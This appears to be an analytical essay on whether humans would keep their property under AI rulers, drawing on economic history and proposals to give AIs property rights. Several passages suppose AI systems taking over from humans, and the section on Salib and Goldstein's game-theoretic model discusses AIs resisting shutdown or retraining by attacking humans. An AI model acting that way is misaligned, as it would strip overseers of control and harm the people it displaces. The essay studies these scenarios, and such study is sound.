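It is hard to show that good institutions make countries rich, because rich countries can also afford better courts. Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson tried to separate the two effects in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). They argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and demanded the rights they had at home. Where disease killed most newcomers, colonial powers set up institutions to extract wealth, which independent governments later inherited.

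The three economists collected historical death rates among soldiers, sailors and bishops for 64 former colonies. The yearly rate was about 9 per thousand in New Zealand and about 2,000 per thousand in Nigeria, where the rate could exceed 1,000 because new arrivals kept replacing the dead. They used these rates to isolate differences in institutions, measured by ratings of how well each country protected investors from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. Then they compared incomes in 1995.

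Their estimate implied that moving from Nigeria's rating of 5.6 out of 10 to Chile's 7.8 would eventually make a country about seven times richer. The actual income gap between Chile and Nigeria was about elevenfold.

The economist David Albouy objected that the death rates for 36 of the 64 countries were borrowed from other countries, and that the data mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who died more often. After he changed the sample and adjusted for these differences, the link between settler deaths and modern institutions became too weak to support the conclusion.

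Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2009) replied to an earlier version of this critique, arguing that campaign and barracks death rates couldn't be systematically separated. They also found that a small correction to Albouy's classification removed its effect on their results. In 2012, they objected that he had discarded almost 60 percent of their sample, and showed that their results got stronger when they capped the most extreme death rates. This makes it less likely that a few bad figures produced the result, but it doesn't fix the problem that some countries' death rates were borrowed from elsewhere.

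Edward Glaeser and three co-authors raised a different problem in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). Settlers brought education as well as ideas about rights. When Glaeser's team used settler deaths to compare the two explanations, schooling predicted income but limits on government did not. Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego responded in 2014 with historical data on schooling and Protestant missions, and again found that institutions had a large effect.

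Glaeser's team also noted that a rating of expropriation risk records how a government behaves, whether or not anything forces it to behave that way. A dictator who chooses to leave property alone can score as well as a government that courts and voters restrain. Likewise, if AI rulers seized nothing for ten years, human owners could not tell from that record whether the AIs were unable to take their property or had not yet wanted it.

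*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson, covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and does not rely on colonial death rates. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so some of their later growth may be ordinary recovery rather than an effect of democracy. To account for this, the team adjusted for each country's recent growth, and in some estimates used waves of democracy in neighbouring countries. They found that becoming democratic raised income per person by about 20 percent over the following 25 years. AI rulers would gain much less from democracy if machines did nearly all the work.

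### Which human powers would survive

Historically, people outside the elite have had de facto power because rulers needed their labour, military service, taxes or cooperation, or feared their revolt. These sources of power would probably weaken at different speeds under AI rule.

Labour has been especially important. Acemoglu told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he knew of no society that had sustained shared prosperity except through growing wages and employment. In the decades after the Second World War, a company that wanted to make more cars had to hire more workers, and unions and laws helped them get a share of the profits. Automation breaks this link by letting a company expand while dismissing workers.

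Carvalho thinks human-level AI would end a mutual dependence between rich and poor that even feudalism preserved. A medieval lord specialised in violence and could not grow his own food, so he needed the peasants he exploited. An owner of capable robots might not need anybody. Strikes would then work only in the few jobs that machines still could not do.

Military service gave people power in two ways. States with large armies had to keep many citizens healthy and reasonably willing to fight, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. By 1918 some German army units were in open revolt, and the old elite had little choice but to accept democracy. Boix describes how military technologies, from metal arms to chemical weapons, have repeatedly shifted the balance of power between states and citizens. An army of AI-controlled weapons would shift it far toward the state, because generals would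 no longer need to consider what conscripts thought.

People who pay taxes can bargain over them, as Parliament did with William III. Carvalho expects this bargaining power to shrink even under human elites. In his example, a wealthy family owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, wages and purchases. If the family converts the factory to build robots that grow its food and clean its house, most of the taxable transactions disappear. The state would then have to bargain with whoever controls the robots. Human owners under AI rule would still pay taxes on dividends and rents, but rulers who could seize the shares and land would not need the owners' permission to collect.

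The franchise model depends on people's power to revolt, and Acemoglu thinks AI could provoke a revolt. According to Lichtenberg, he said that revolutions have followed wherever 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find jobs, but also that revolutions are hard to predict. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* that Acemoglu said in August that a society in which 50 to 70 percent of people were jobless and felt dispensable could not remain a liberal democracy. He was describing an outcome to avoid, not making a forecast.

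Carvalho fears nearly the opposite, that revolt will stop frightening anyone. He cites research showing that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying AI facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases helped suppress it. He also expects AI-made virtual worlds to distract people from politics. *Tearing at the Seams?* reviews theories of how democracy arose and finds that large-scale automation of labour and rising inequality threaten it most.

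Both fears could come true, one after the other. If AI took most office jobs before robots could replace police officers and soldiers, millions of angry people would face a state that still depended on humans to control them. The threat of revolt might be strongest then. The franchise model implies that people should use that period to win lasting control rather than settle for a monthly payment, which could stop once robots replaced the police.

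Consent is useful to rulers because willing people are easier to govern than people who have to be forced. Acemoglu told Mounk that a dictatorship can survive for a long time without true legitimacy, but a liberal democracy can't survive unless people support it and take part. A ruler who needs people to run factories has to care somewhat about their attitude, while one who only needs them to stay out of the way can manage with much less consent.

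### Can institutions outlast the power behind them?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control without AIs suddenly seizing power. Governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to keep them running. If companies, ministries and media organisations each replaced people with AI for sensible reasons, people would slowly lose the influence that comes from being needed.

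Kulveit's team thinks losses in one area would make the others harder to defend. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby for weaker labour laws, while AI-written media made the change seem natural. People might hope to correct the economy through politics, but the money and arguments in politics would increasingly come from AI too. The team thinks the result could be effectively irreversible.

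*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical of parts of the paper but praises its point about culture. Ideas that made people unable to work or feed themselves could not spread far in the past, because the societies that adopted them would have failed. Once machines do the work, such ideas could spread without that check.

Formal rights might survive all of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more decisions to AI. People then get worse at making these decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. They still vote, but fewer and fewer important choices depend on the result.

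Two 2026 papers reply to this pessimism. *How to Count AIs* proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners. It considers the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment, and answers that the remedies are political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit's team, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. That assumption could fail, since chip factories and data centres need a stable society around them, at least for now.

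Institutions can also slow the removal of rights, because repealing a constitutional right takes time and organisation, and officials often go on applying familiar rules. But the answer in *How to Count AIs* works best while humans staff the offices that carry out voters' decisions. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that courts, parties and civil society depend on the underlying distribution of power. If AIs ran the police and the treasury, an election would change policy only if those AIs obeyed the winner.

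Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that nobody takes the vote back once it is granted is doubtful under AI rule. In nineteenth-century Britain, a government that tried to cancel the reforms would have faced the same crowds that had won them, with unions and parties to lead them. Humans who had no labour to withdraw and no chance of winning a fight would have only the text of the law to protect them.

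Carvalho wants countries to act before that happens. He proposes stronger competition policy to keep AI companies from gaining too much economic control, national AI systems outside the United States, and legislatures with some seats held by ordinary people chosen by lot. All three would help keep control of AI spread among many people, but they would do little once nobody controlled the AIs.

AI rulers might still allow a right that took little from them, as British elites did when they gave women the vote. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, paying every human today's average income would take only about 1 percent of output. But owners of land and stock are entitled to a fraction of output, so the amount they are owed grows with the economy. The AIs might therefore offer the retired teacher a comfortable pension and stop paying her dividends.

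Human owners in this world would be more like the old elite in the franchise model than like the poor, because they would be wealthy people who had handed power to someone else. In the example, each member of the elite still had 40 coins a year after losing control, because the new majority could not tax above 50 percent without driving wealth out of its reach, and it had to divide the revenue equally, which gave each former ruler 10 coins back.

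If the majority could keep the revenue for itself, the former rulers would have only 30. If the majority could also find and tax everything the former rulers owned, they would have nothing, and everybody else would have 25. AIs that kept the registers and ran the factories could do both.

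## Owners whom rulers could do without: the historical record

Human rulers have often had the chance to take everything from owners they no longer needed. Olson thought a far-sighted ruler would still hold back, because other owners would notice the seizure and invest less. But those owners will invest less only if they think they could be next, so a ruler may lose nothing by robbing a group that everyone else regards as different from themselves.

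### England's Jewish lenders

In the mid-thirteenth century, England had about 4 million people, of whom between 3,000 and 5,000 were Jews. They supplied much of the country's credit, because the Church forbade Christians to lend at interest and few other trades were open to Jews. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama 2010) describes how English kings made money from this lending.

In 1190 a mob massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of what its leaders owed them. Richard I, who lost tax revenue as a result, set up a system to protect such loans. From 1194 lenders had to record each one, and officials kept copies in locked chests and helped to collect overdue debts. But the king could also use the records to see what every lender owned, which made their property easier to take.

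Kings taxed Jewish lenders through tallages, levies they could set at any level without anyone's consent. In the 1230s a typical tallage was £3,000, and the community had several years to pay. Then Henry III ran short of money for his foreign wars, and Parliament refused him new taxes. He demanded £13,333 from the Jews in 1241 and another £40,000 in 1244. He also forbade them to leave, while some rulers in central and eastern Europe were inviting Jewish lenders to settle. Koyama thinks the freedom to leave would have limited what the king could take.

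To pay the tallages, lenders called in loans early and sold others at a discount to rich courtiers, who then seized the land that smaller landowners had pledged. This made the lenders poorer and gave the landowners another reason to hate them. *Edward I and the Expulsion of the Jews* (Ovrut, 1977) calculates that tallages fell from about 13 percent of royal revenue between 1233 and 1257 to less than 4 percent between 1271 and 1290. By then Edward I had other bankers. The Riccardi, an Italian firm from Lucca, spent about £18,500 a year on his behalf, eleven times the average tallage.

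In July 1290 Edward ordered all Jews to leave England by November. They could take their movable possessions, but he kept their houses and the debts that people owed them.

Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, explains such confiscations by treating a deal between a king and his financiers as self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it only while it benefits from doing so. By his figures, the Jews of England had at most £6,000 left in the 1270s, while Italian merchants bought more than £23,000 worth of English wool in a typical year. The king would therefore lose little by ending his relationship with the Jews, and he had much to gain from dealing with the Italians.

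Koyama objects that Edward owed the Jewish lenders nothing, so he had no debt to escape. Koyama thinks this also counts against a similar account by the economist Yoram Barzel. Edward gave many of the houses to his supporters and collected little of the £20,000 in debts he took over. (That sum is hard to reconcile with Veitch's £6,000, unless many of the debts were worthless.) The Italians also lent only to a small elite, so they did not replace Jewish lenders for ordinary landowners.

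In Koyama's account, Edward I expelled the Jews from England to get a tax. In 1275, landowners in Parliament had granted him a duty on exported wool in return for an end to Jewish moneylending, but the lending continued. By 1290 he was known for breaking his word, and Parliament had no reason to trust another promise while there were still Jews he could license to lend. Expelling them made the promise credible, and Parliament then granted him £116,346, the largest single tax that any medieval king of England received. It equaled about 70 years of tallages, the taxes he levied on the Jews, at their recent rate.

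Ovrut also doubts that finance alone explains the expulsion, since a king so short of money would normally have kept even a small source of it. The wool duty and the Italians explain why Edward could do without the lenders, and the bargain with Parliament explains why he chose to expel them. This account is worse for weak owners than Veitch's, because in it Edward made a credible commitment to powerful people by ruining weak ones.

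Other owners were not alarmed. Christian lenders had kept a separate debt registry since 1283. Edward broke with the Riccardi in 1294 and seized their assets because they could not finance a war with France, but another Italian firm, the Frescobaldi of Florence, was soon lending to him.

### Native American land

Native American nations sold furs to the first European colonists and were valuable allies in the wars that Britain, France and later the United States fought over the continent. After 1815 Britain stopped backing nations that resisted the United States. By then settlers mostly wanted farmland, which they could work without its owners' help.

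*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) asked why settlers and their governments at first mostly bought this land and later mostly fought for it. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. Warfare then became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west.

Both sides lose by fighting, so both should prefer a bargain, but its terms depend on what each side expects from a war. An example with invented numbers shows how a change in military strength affects those terms. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 50 to the nation that owns it. Suppose also that war would cost the owners 15, and that negotiating a treaty and making other settlers obey it would cost the settlers 25.

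| Settlers' chance of winning and cost of war | What fighting is worth to them | The most they would pay | The least the owners would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, cost 30 | 20 | 55 | 10 |
| 80%, cost 15 | 65 | 10 | 0 |
| 90%, cost 10 | 80 | They fight | 0 |

The owners would never sell for less than 50 if nobody could attack them. In the first row, the threat of war means they might have to accept 10. In the second row, the two sides still sign a treaty, but the land goes for almost nothing. In the last row, the settlers would rather fight than accept the land as a gift, because the treaty would cost them more than the war.

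Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the shift from trade to raids to the growth of a standing army. Settlers who fought in their own militia bore the costs of a war themselves, whereas taxpayers far from the frontier paid for the army. Candela and Geloso (2021) describe a similar shift in Canada and date the worst of the violence in the United States to the years after the Civil War.

The middle row of the table is a reason not to take treaties as evidence that property was safe. Wood (1992) studied treaty terms in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the United States used its military strength to pay less for land. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion and Activism* (2020) goes further and argues that relations short of open war were also coercive, so raiding and trading were never clearly separate choices.

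Winning in court did not help much either. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops drove most of the Cherokee out under a treaty that only a small faction had signed. After 1887 the federal government took land by dividing many reservations into individual plots and selling what it called the surplus. Native-owned land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

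Settlers still trusted their own titles despite this. According to Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), historians usually explain American growth by abundant land and strong property rights. The three economists object that this account treats the continent as empty, when other people had already made the land productive. Settlers' property rights were strong even though the earlier owners' rights to the same land had proved weak.

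### Japan's samurai

Japan's samurai were a hereditary warrior class who, with their families, made up about 5 percent of the population. Their lords paid them yearly stipends in rice for military service and administration. A group of mostly lower-ranking samurai took over the national government in 1868 and later abolished their own class's stipends.

In 1871 the government persuaded the lords to give up their domains by leaving each of them a tenth of his domain's revenue and taking over his debts. It also took over the stipends, which made up roughly a third of its spending. In 1873 it began to conscript commoners into a national army. Once it had soldiers who were not samurai, it no longer had to honour the terms it had offered when the lords commanded most of the troops. In 1876 it replaced all stipends with government bonds.

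The smallest stipends became bonds worth 14 years' income that paid 7 percent interest, so the holder kept about 98 percent of his yearly income. The largest became bonds worth five years' income at 5 percent, which cut the holder's income by three quarters. Earlier cuts had already left many small stipends too low to live on.

Some samurai rebelled. The conscript army defeated the largest revolt, in the southern domain of Satsuma, in 1877. The government paid for the war largely by printing money, and the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880. The samurai's bonds still paid full interest, but that interest bought about half as much rice. Many former samurai sold their bonds.

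The reform does not seem to have frightened other owners. In the same years, the government gave farmers title certificates for their land and let them sell it. It also allowed banks to use the new bonds as capital, and within three years Japan had more than 150 national banks. The samurai had been a cost to almost everyone else, so other people could easily believe that the government would stop with the samurai.

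### Irish estates and English commons

After 1688, the English Parliament protected its members' wealth far better than other people's, though North and Weingast credit it with making the government's promises credible. Catholic landowners in Ireland had backed James II and lost. A treaty in 1691 promised many of them that they could keep their estates if they submitted. That same year, the English Parliament imposed an oath that kept Catholics out of the Irish Parliament, which later confirmed only part of the treaty.

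The English Parliament had much of the confiscated land sold to help pay for the war, which it was also financing with its new long-term debt. The land taken from Catholics therefore made the lenders slightly more secure. The historian J. G. Simms estimated that Catholics owned 59 percent of Irish land in 1641, 22 percent in 1688 and 14 percent in 1703. New Protestant landlords took over the estates, and the tenants farmed them as before.

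After that, from 1704, the Irish Parliament barred Catholics from buying land or leasing it for more than 31 years. It also required a Catholic's estate to be split among all his sons unless the eldest joined the Protestant church. If each owner had three sons, a 900-acre estate would be split into 100-acre farms in two generations. By the 1770s Catholics held only about 5 percent of the land, though this was partly because many owners had converted to keep it.

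Many English villagers had rights to use land they did not own outright. They could graze animals on the common or on the open fields after harvest, cut turf for fuel and dig clay for building. Between 1750 and 1830 Parliament passed thousands of enclosure acts, which abolished these rights parish by parish and divided the land into private farms. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) counts 5,383 acts in all, in a country of about 15,000 parishes.

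Until Parliament set up this procedure, a whole parish could be enclosed only if every landowner agreed. Parliament usually required consent only from the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land by value, so a single owner with that share could outvote everyone else. Commissioners then heard claims and awarded plots in exchange for old rights. People with written titles could prove what they owned, but many users of the commons could point only to custom, and some rights brought no compensation.

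Even villagers who received land could lose it. Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average, for surveys, fences and roads. A farmer with 20 acres would owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, and might have to sell.

Karl Marx called enclosure a form of robbery. The historian E. P. Thompson agreed, and added that it followed rules made by property owners. Heldring and colleagues report that most scholars now find little corruption in the process, though a lawful process could still be very unequal. Bogart and Richardson (2010), in *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain*, take a more favourable view. They treat enclosure acts as one of several kinds of act that freed land from outdated restrictions, and they find that Parliament passed more of these acts when trade grew and interest rates fell. They describe the process as consensual, but only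 some people's consent counted.

To estimate the effects of enclosure, Heldring's team compared parishes using the rate at which Parliament approved petitions from nearby places. They estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent in parishes whose decision to enclose depended on Parliament's attitude, but by only about 10 percent in the average parish. They also estimate that it raised the inequality of landholdings by 22 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier study by the economist Robert Allen found a yield gain of just 1.9 percent.

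Enclosure gave large owners no reason to invest less. In Barton-upon-Humber, Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 percent of the parish once the commissioners had finished. Weingast's theory suggests that the smaller owners found no allies because an act that has passed through every proper stage does not look like a violation, so nobody else takes it as a signal to resist.

### Protection for some owners only

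Selective enforcement means protecting the property of some owners while leaving others exposed. *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), a book by Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer, explains how it can keep an economy going even in a country with weak courts and frequent revolts. This is possible because an investor only needs the government to protect her own factory.

Wasserman (2005), in *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business*, summarises the case of Mexico from 1876 to 1929. The dictator Porfirio Díaz needed investment but could not collect enough tax or borrow abroad, and he gave up on protecting everyone's property. Instead, he granted monopolies and tariffs to a small group of bankers and industrialists, and gave powerful politicians a share of the profits. An 1897 law let each state governor award one bank charter, and the governors gave these to their allies. If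 Díaz had then robbed one of these banks, he would have made an enemy of a governor who could raise a revolt.

The three economists call this vertical political integration. It needs a ruler, owners and a third party strong enough to punish the ruler if he takes the owners' property. In return, the third party gets a share of the owners' income. Suppose a mill owner earns 100 a year and pays 20 to a local strongman. If the ruler takes the mill, the strongman loses his 20, so he has a reason to punish the ruler. A farmer who earns the same but pays nobody has no such defender.

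The revolution that began in 1910 severely strained the system. The winning side in the civil war closed two thirds of the banks, took the coin reserves of several large ones and printed worthless money. But *Industry*, the book's chapter on manufacturing, finds that political turmoil did little lasting damage to factories outside 1914 to 1917. Oil output rose from under 4 million barrels in 1910 to more than 190 million in 1921. Batero Portilla (2019), in *Reseña*, reports that farming suffered only moderately and temporarily, partly because the armies needed crops to feed their troops.

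Property owners regained protection when the new rulers found new enforcers. Labour unions became the enforcers in manufacturing, in return for higher wages and secure jobs, and generals did the same for large landowners. Banks lent to leading politicians and grew quickly again in the 1920s, although the industry took decades to recover fully. Haber and Razo (1998), in *Political Instability And Economic Performance*, conclude that the revolution hurt investment and growth less than existing theories would predict.

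Critics doubt how far the book's argument holds. Ponce Ugolini (2006) points out that it covers a single country, does not separate property rights from other causes of growth and never establishes what share of the economy the protected groups made up. Musacchio and Gómez-Galvarriato argue in a draft paper, *Public Finance, Foreign Creditors, and the Costs of the Mexican Revolution*, that instability did lasting harm by shutting the government out of foreign credit. Mexico stopped paying its foreign lenders in 1914, and two later agreements with them collapsed after further rebellions. The health of factories is also weak evidence of how everyone else fared. Musacchio and Gómez-Galvarriato cite an estimate that the revolution left Mexico with 2.1 million fewer people through deaths, lost births and emigration.

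Even so, the evidence suggests that a government can rob some people without scaring off all investment. Mexico's investors watched the government rob banks, villages and foreign bondholders, and many kept investing because they had protectors of their own.

The people Díaz did not protect could still threaten his rule, though. Many villages lost land to large estates and surveying companies, and their anger helped to start the revolution. *The Mexican Economy, 1870-1930* traces the revolution to how his regime had distributed its gains. AI rulers who robbed humans and protected each other would have a similar system, but they would have little reason to fear a revolution.

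### Owners who kept their wealth

These cases are not a fair sample. Historians write about expulsions and confiscations because they were dramatic, and nobody keeps a list of the weak owners whom rulers left alone. It is also easy to call an owner replaceable after someone has replaced him. A proper test would list all the owners whom rulers could have done without at a given date and track what happened to each. Nobody seems to have done this. But two groups lost power and stayed rich for a long time, which shows that owners can keep their wealth after losing power.

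When the British East India Company conquered Bengal, it had too few officials to collect taxes from millions of farmers. In 1793 it recognised the zamindars, who had collected taxes for earlier rulers, as owners of the land. They had to pay the Company about ten elevenths of their rents, but it promised never to raise the sum. Officials auctioned the estates of those who fell behind, and land that owed roughly two fifths of the revenue of Bengal and Bihar had changed hands by 1807. The families that kept or bought estates did very well, because rents and prices rose over the next century while the tax stayed fixed in money. By 1900 the tax took perhaps a quarter of what tenants paid.

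India's princes came closer to losing their states. From 1848 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural heir, and in 1856 he took the large kingdom of Awadh, saying it was badly governed. British officials then gave villagers much of the land that Awadh's great landlords had controlled. In 1857 Indian soldiers mutinied, and many of those landlords joined them. Most princes elsewhere stayed loyal or neutral, and some sent troops to help the British.

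After the revolt, Britain promised to annex no more states and allowed princes to adopt heirs. It also returned most of the land in Awadh to landlords who submitted. The revolt had shown that Indian elites could do Britain great damage or give it useful help. The princes also governed about two fifths of the subcontinent at little cost to Britain, which ran the rest with around a thousand senior civil servants. The princes survived because Britain could not easily do without them, so they are hardly an exception to the pattern.

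Their protection ended with British rule in 1947. The new Indian government had its own army and officials, as well as voters who wanted land. In the 1950s state governments abolished the zamindars' estates and often paid for them in low-interest bonds. The princes gave up their states in return for yearly payments that the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. In 1970, when the government tried to stop recognising the princes, the Supreme Court ruled against it. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments.

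The British aristocracy is a better example of owners who kept their property after others could have replaced them. In the 1870s fewer than 7,000 people owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The aristocracy then lost control of the House of Commons as more men got the vote, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over taxes. Tenant farmers could have worked the land without them. But no government confiscated their estates, and the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 percent of England.

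The landed families did pay a great deal of tax. The top rate of duty on inherited estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. A fortune taxed at 40 percent at each of three inheritances would shrink to about a fifth of its size. Many families avoided some of the tax by giving property away early or putting it in trusts, and many sold land and bought shares.

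The law helped landed aristocrats because it treated them as part of a large class of property owners. A duty on big estates fell on dukes but also on manufacturers and bankers, who had influence. Millions of voters came to own houses or savings, and a rule that let the government take a duke's land without payment might have threatened their property too. The change was also slow enough for families to adapt.

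Influence in Parliament helped Irish landlords sell their land on good terms, even though most Irish voters wanted them gone by 1900. The landlords had friends and relatives in both houses. In 1903 Parliament lent tenants the money to buy their farms, and landlords who sold received the full price plus a 12 percent bonus. Many of the estates had come from Catholic owners who had received nothing for them two centuries earlier.

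### Taking without seizing

Rulers in these cases took property in at least four ways. An asset that pays 100 a year forever is worth 2,000 at an interest rate of 5 percent. The table shows what various policies would leave its owner, measured in the old prices.

| What the ruler does | Yearly income left | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes the asset | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes the income at 40% | 60 | 1,200 |
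| Lets prices double while the payment stays the same | 50 | 1,000 |
| Swaps it for permanent bonds worth ten years' income, paying 6% | 60 | 1,200 |
| Makes the same swap, then lets prices double | 30 | 600 |

Open seizure is the easiest of these for other owners to recognise, so it is the most likely to alarm them. A tax can take just as much over time, but it usually covers everyone with the same kind of wealth, which gives weak owners some powerful allies. The tallages on the Jews did so much harm because only Jews had to pay them.

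Inflation hurts people who hold claims to fixed sums, such as bonds and pensions, and spares those who hold land. It can even help landowners, as it helped the zamindars whose taxes were fixed. A ruler can also claim he never meant to cause it.

Forced conversion may be the most dangerous in the long run, because it leaves the owner with a different kind of property. Samurai held stipends, a claim that many armed men shared and would defend, until the government replaced them with bonds, whose value the treasury could reduce by printing money. The princes exchanged territory for a payment that Parliament could stop. If AI rulers offered the retired teacher a generous pension for her house and shares, she might be no poorer on the day she signed, but the pension would be easier to cut later than the house would have been to take.

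### Ways out that only humans had

Because everyone in these cases was human, some of the weak could join the strong. Irish Catholics could keep their estates by becoming Protestants. Former samurai became army officers, policemen and teachers, and many of their sons did well in the new Japan. British aristocrats married the daughters of American millionaires. Jews in medieval England could convert to Christianity, but until 1280 a convert forfeited all his property to the king.

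Over a few generations, many human rulers gained relatives among the people they might have robbed, because owners' children married into the ruling class or rose through its army. Under AI rulers, a human owner's children could do neither, and she could not become an AI to keep her land.

On the other hand, some of the worst losses came from motives that AIs might not share. Religious hatred made the Jews of England and the Catholics of Ireland easy targets, and contempt for Native Americans helped settlers justify taking their land. AIs without such feelings would have less reason to single out human owners for cruelty. But Parliament did not need to hate the villagers of Barton-upon-Humber to abolish their common rights. The larger owners wanted the land, and they already owned enough of it to decide the matter among themselves.

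## Whether AIs' need for property rights would protect human owners

The larger owners of Barton-upon-Humber took away their neighbours' common rights without much fear of losing their own property. Some writers on AI expect AIs to be more careful, because AIs that own property will want it to be safe, and robbing humans might make every AI fear being robbed too. If these writers are right, the retired teacher could keep her house and shares even under rulers who neither need her nor care about her.

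### Why workers don't rob the retired

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog that people should worry less about whether future robots share human values, and more about whether humans and robots live under a law that both accept. He compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has little to sell, so she mainly wants a place where nobody will steal her savings, and she needn't agree with the locals about much else. If robots applied the same law to humans as to each other, people could live well on what they owned long after their skills had lost their value.

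Some readers replied that the robots might exterminate everyone. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), quoting a passage he had written in 1994. Short people could get together tonight and kill all the tall people, he argued, but then blond people might be killed next week, and nobody knows where it would end. Organising the first attack is hard, and it makes the next one easier, so everyone who takes part becomes less safe. Hanson thinks this helps explain why workers don't rob retirees or the idle rich.

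He attached conditions to this. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted robots to work, borrow and lend alongside people under the same institutions. A group with many ties to the rest of society hears early about plots against it and has friends who would suffer from losing it. Robots would also have to gain power gradually and obey the law at every step.

Retirees have protections that human owners might lack under AI rule. They vote, most workers love at least one of them, and nearly every worker expects to become one. An AI might have only the last of these reasons to protect owners, if it expected to stop working some day.

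### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want the law to let AIs own property. Under current law, an AI system has no rights or duties and belongs to whoever created it. It can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner may delete it or keep whatever it earns. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AIs as legal persons.

A program can control money by holding the secret key to a digital wallet, but it doesn't legally own the money and can't sue if someone takes it. An AI could also run a company that owns property. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a gap in American company law could leave software in charge of a company with no human members, though the company, not the software, would still own the property.

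Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes humans and capable AIs towards war. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect the owner to shut it down or retrain it, and the owner can expect it to resist. In their model, each side chooses whether to attack, meaning to try to disable the other permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
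| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A right not to be shut down would be an unreliable solution. Suppose humans grant it but still make AIs work for them. An AI must get more than 1,000 from obeying, or it will attack. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave AIs alone, which invites an attack. Both conditions can hold if the two sides have 5,000 to share, but not if they have 3,999. Granting this right would also reduce humans' gains, so AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

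Salib and Goldstein favor giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, because trade makes both sides richer. No court could enforce an AI's promise not to overthrow humanity, since an AI that broke it would also have removed the courts. But a court can enforce a trade of computer time for a vaccine. Each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but after 1,667 trades each has slightly more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

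| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Once AIs have these rights, peace is an equilibrium, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The two authors would grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

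Their total leaves out discounting, which they say would only mean that more trades were needed. But with steep enough discounting, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, traders would have to value next year's income at about 80 percent or more of this year's. With one trade a year, they would have to value it at more than 99.94 percent.

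A bigger problem for rentiers is that trade has to continue for peace to last. AIs might buy land or minerals from people, but only until they had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, rely on comparative advantage, but they add that the outcome depends on what AIs are short of. AIs might hire people to look after machines and pay them in food and electricity if computer chips were scarce, but they would do better to take the power stations if energy were scarce.

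Both authors accept that their plan fails once humans have nothing to offer, or once AIs can win a war while losing almost nothing. AIs that already ruled would nearly meet the second condition. The plan might help humans and AIs of similar strength avoid a war, but it gives the teacher little security once the AIs are much stronger.

### Owners with nothing to sell

*The case for AI property rights*, an essay Guive Assadi last edited in January 2026, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on humans working. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He would let AIs with stable goals earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares or bonds. Humans could then live entirely off income from their property, and he thinks AIs would still leave that property alone.

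Assadi's first example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because seizing the property would destroy trust in everyone else's property rights. The gain would also be small, at about $3,000 for each of the roughly 340 million other Americans.

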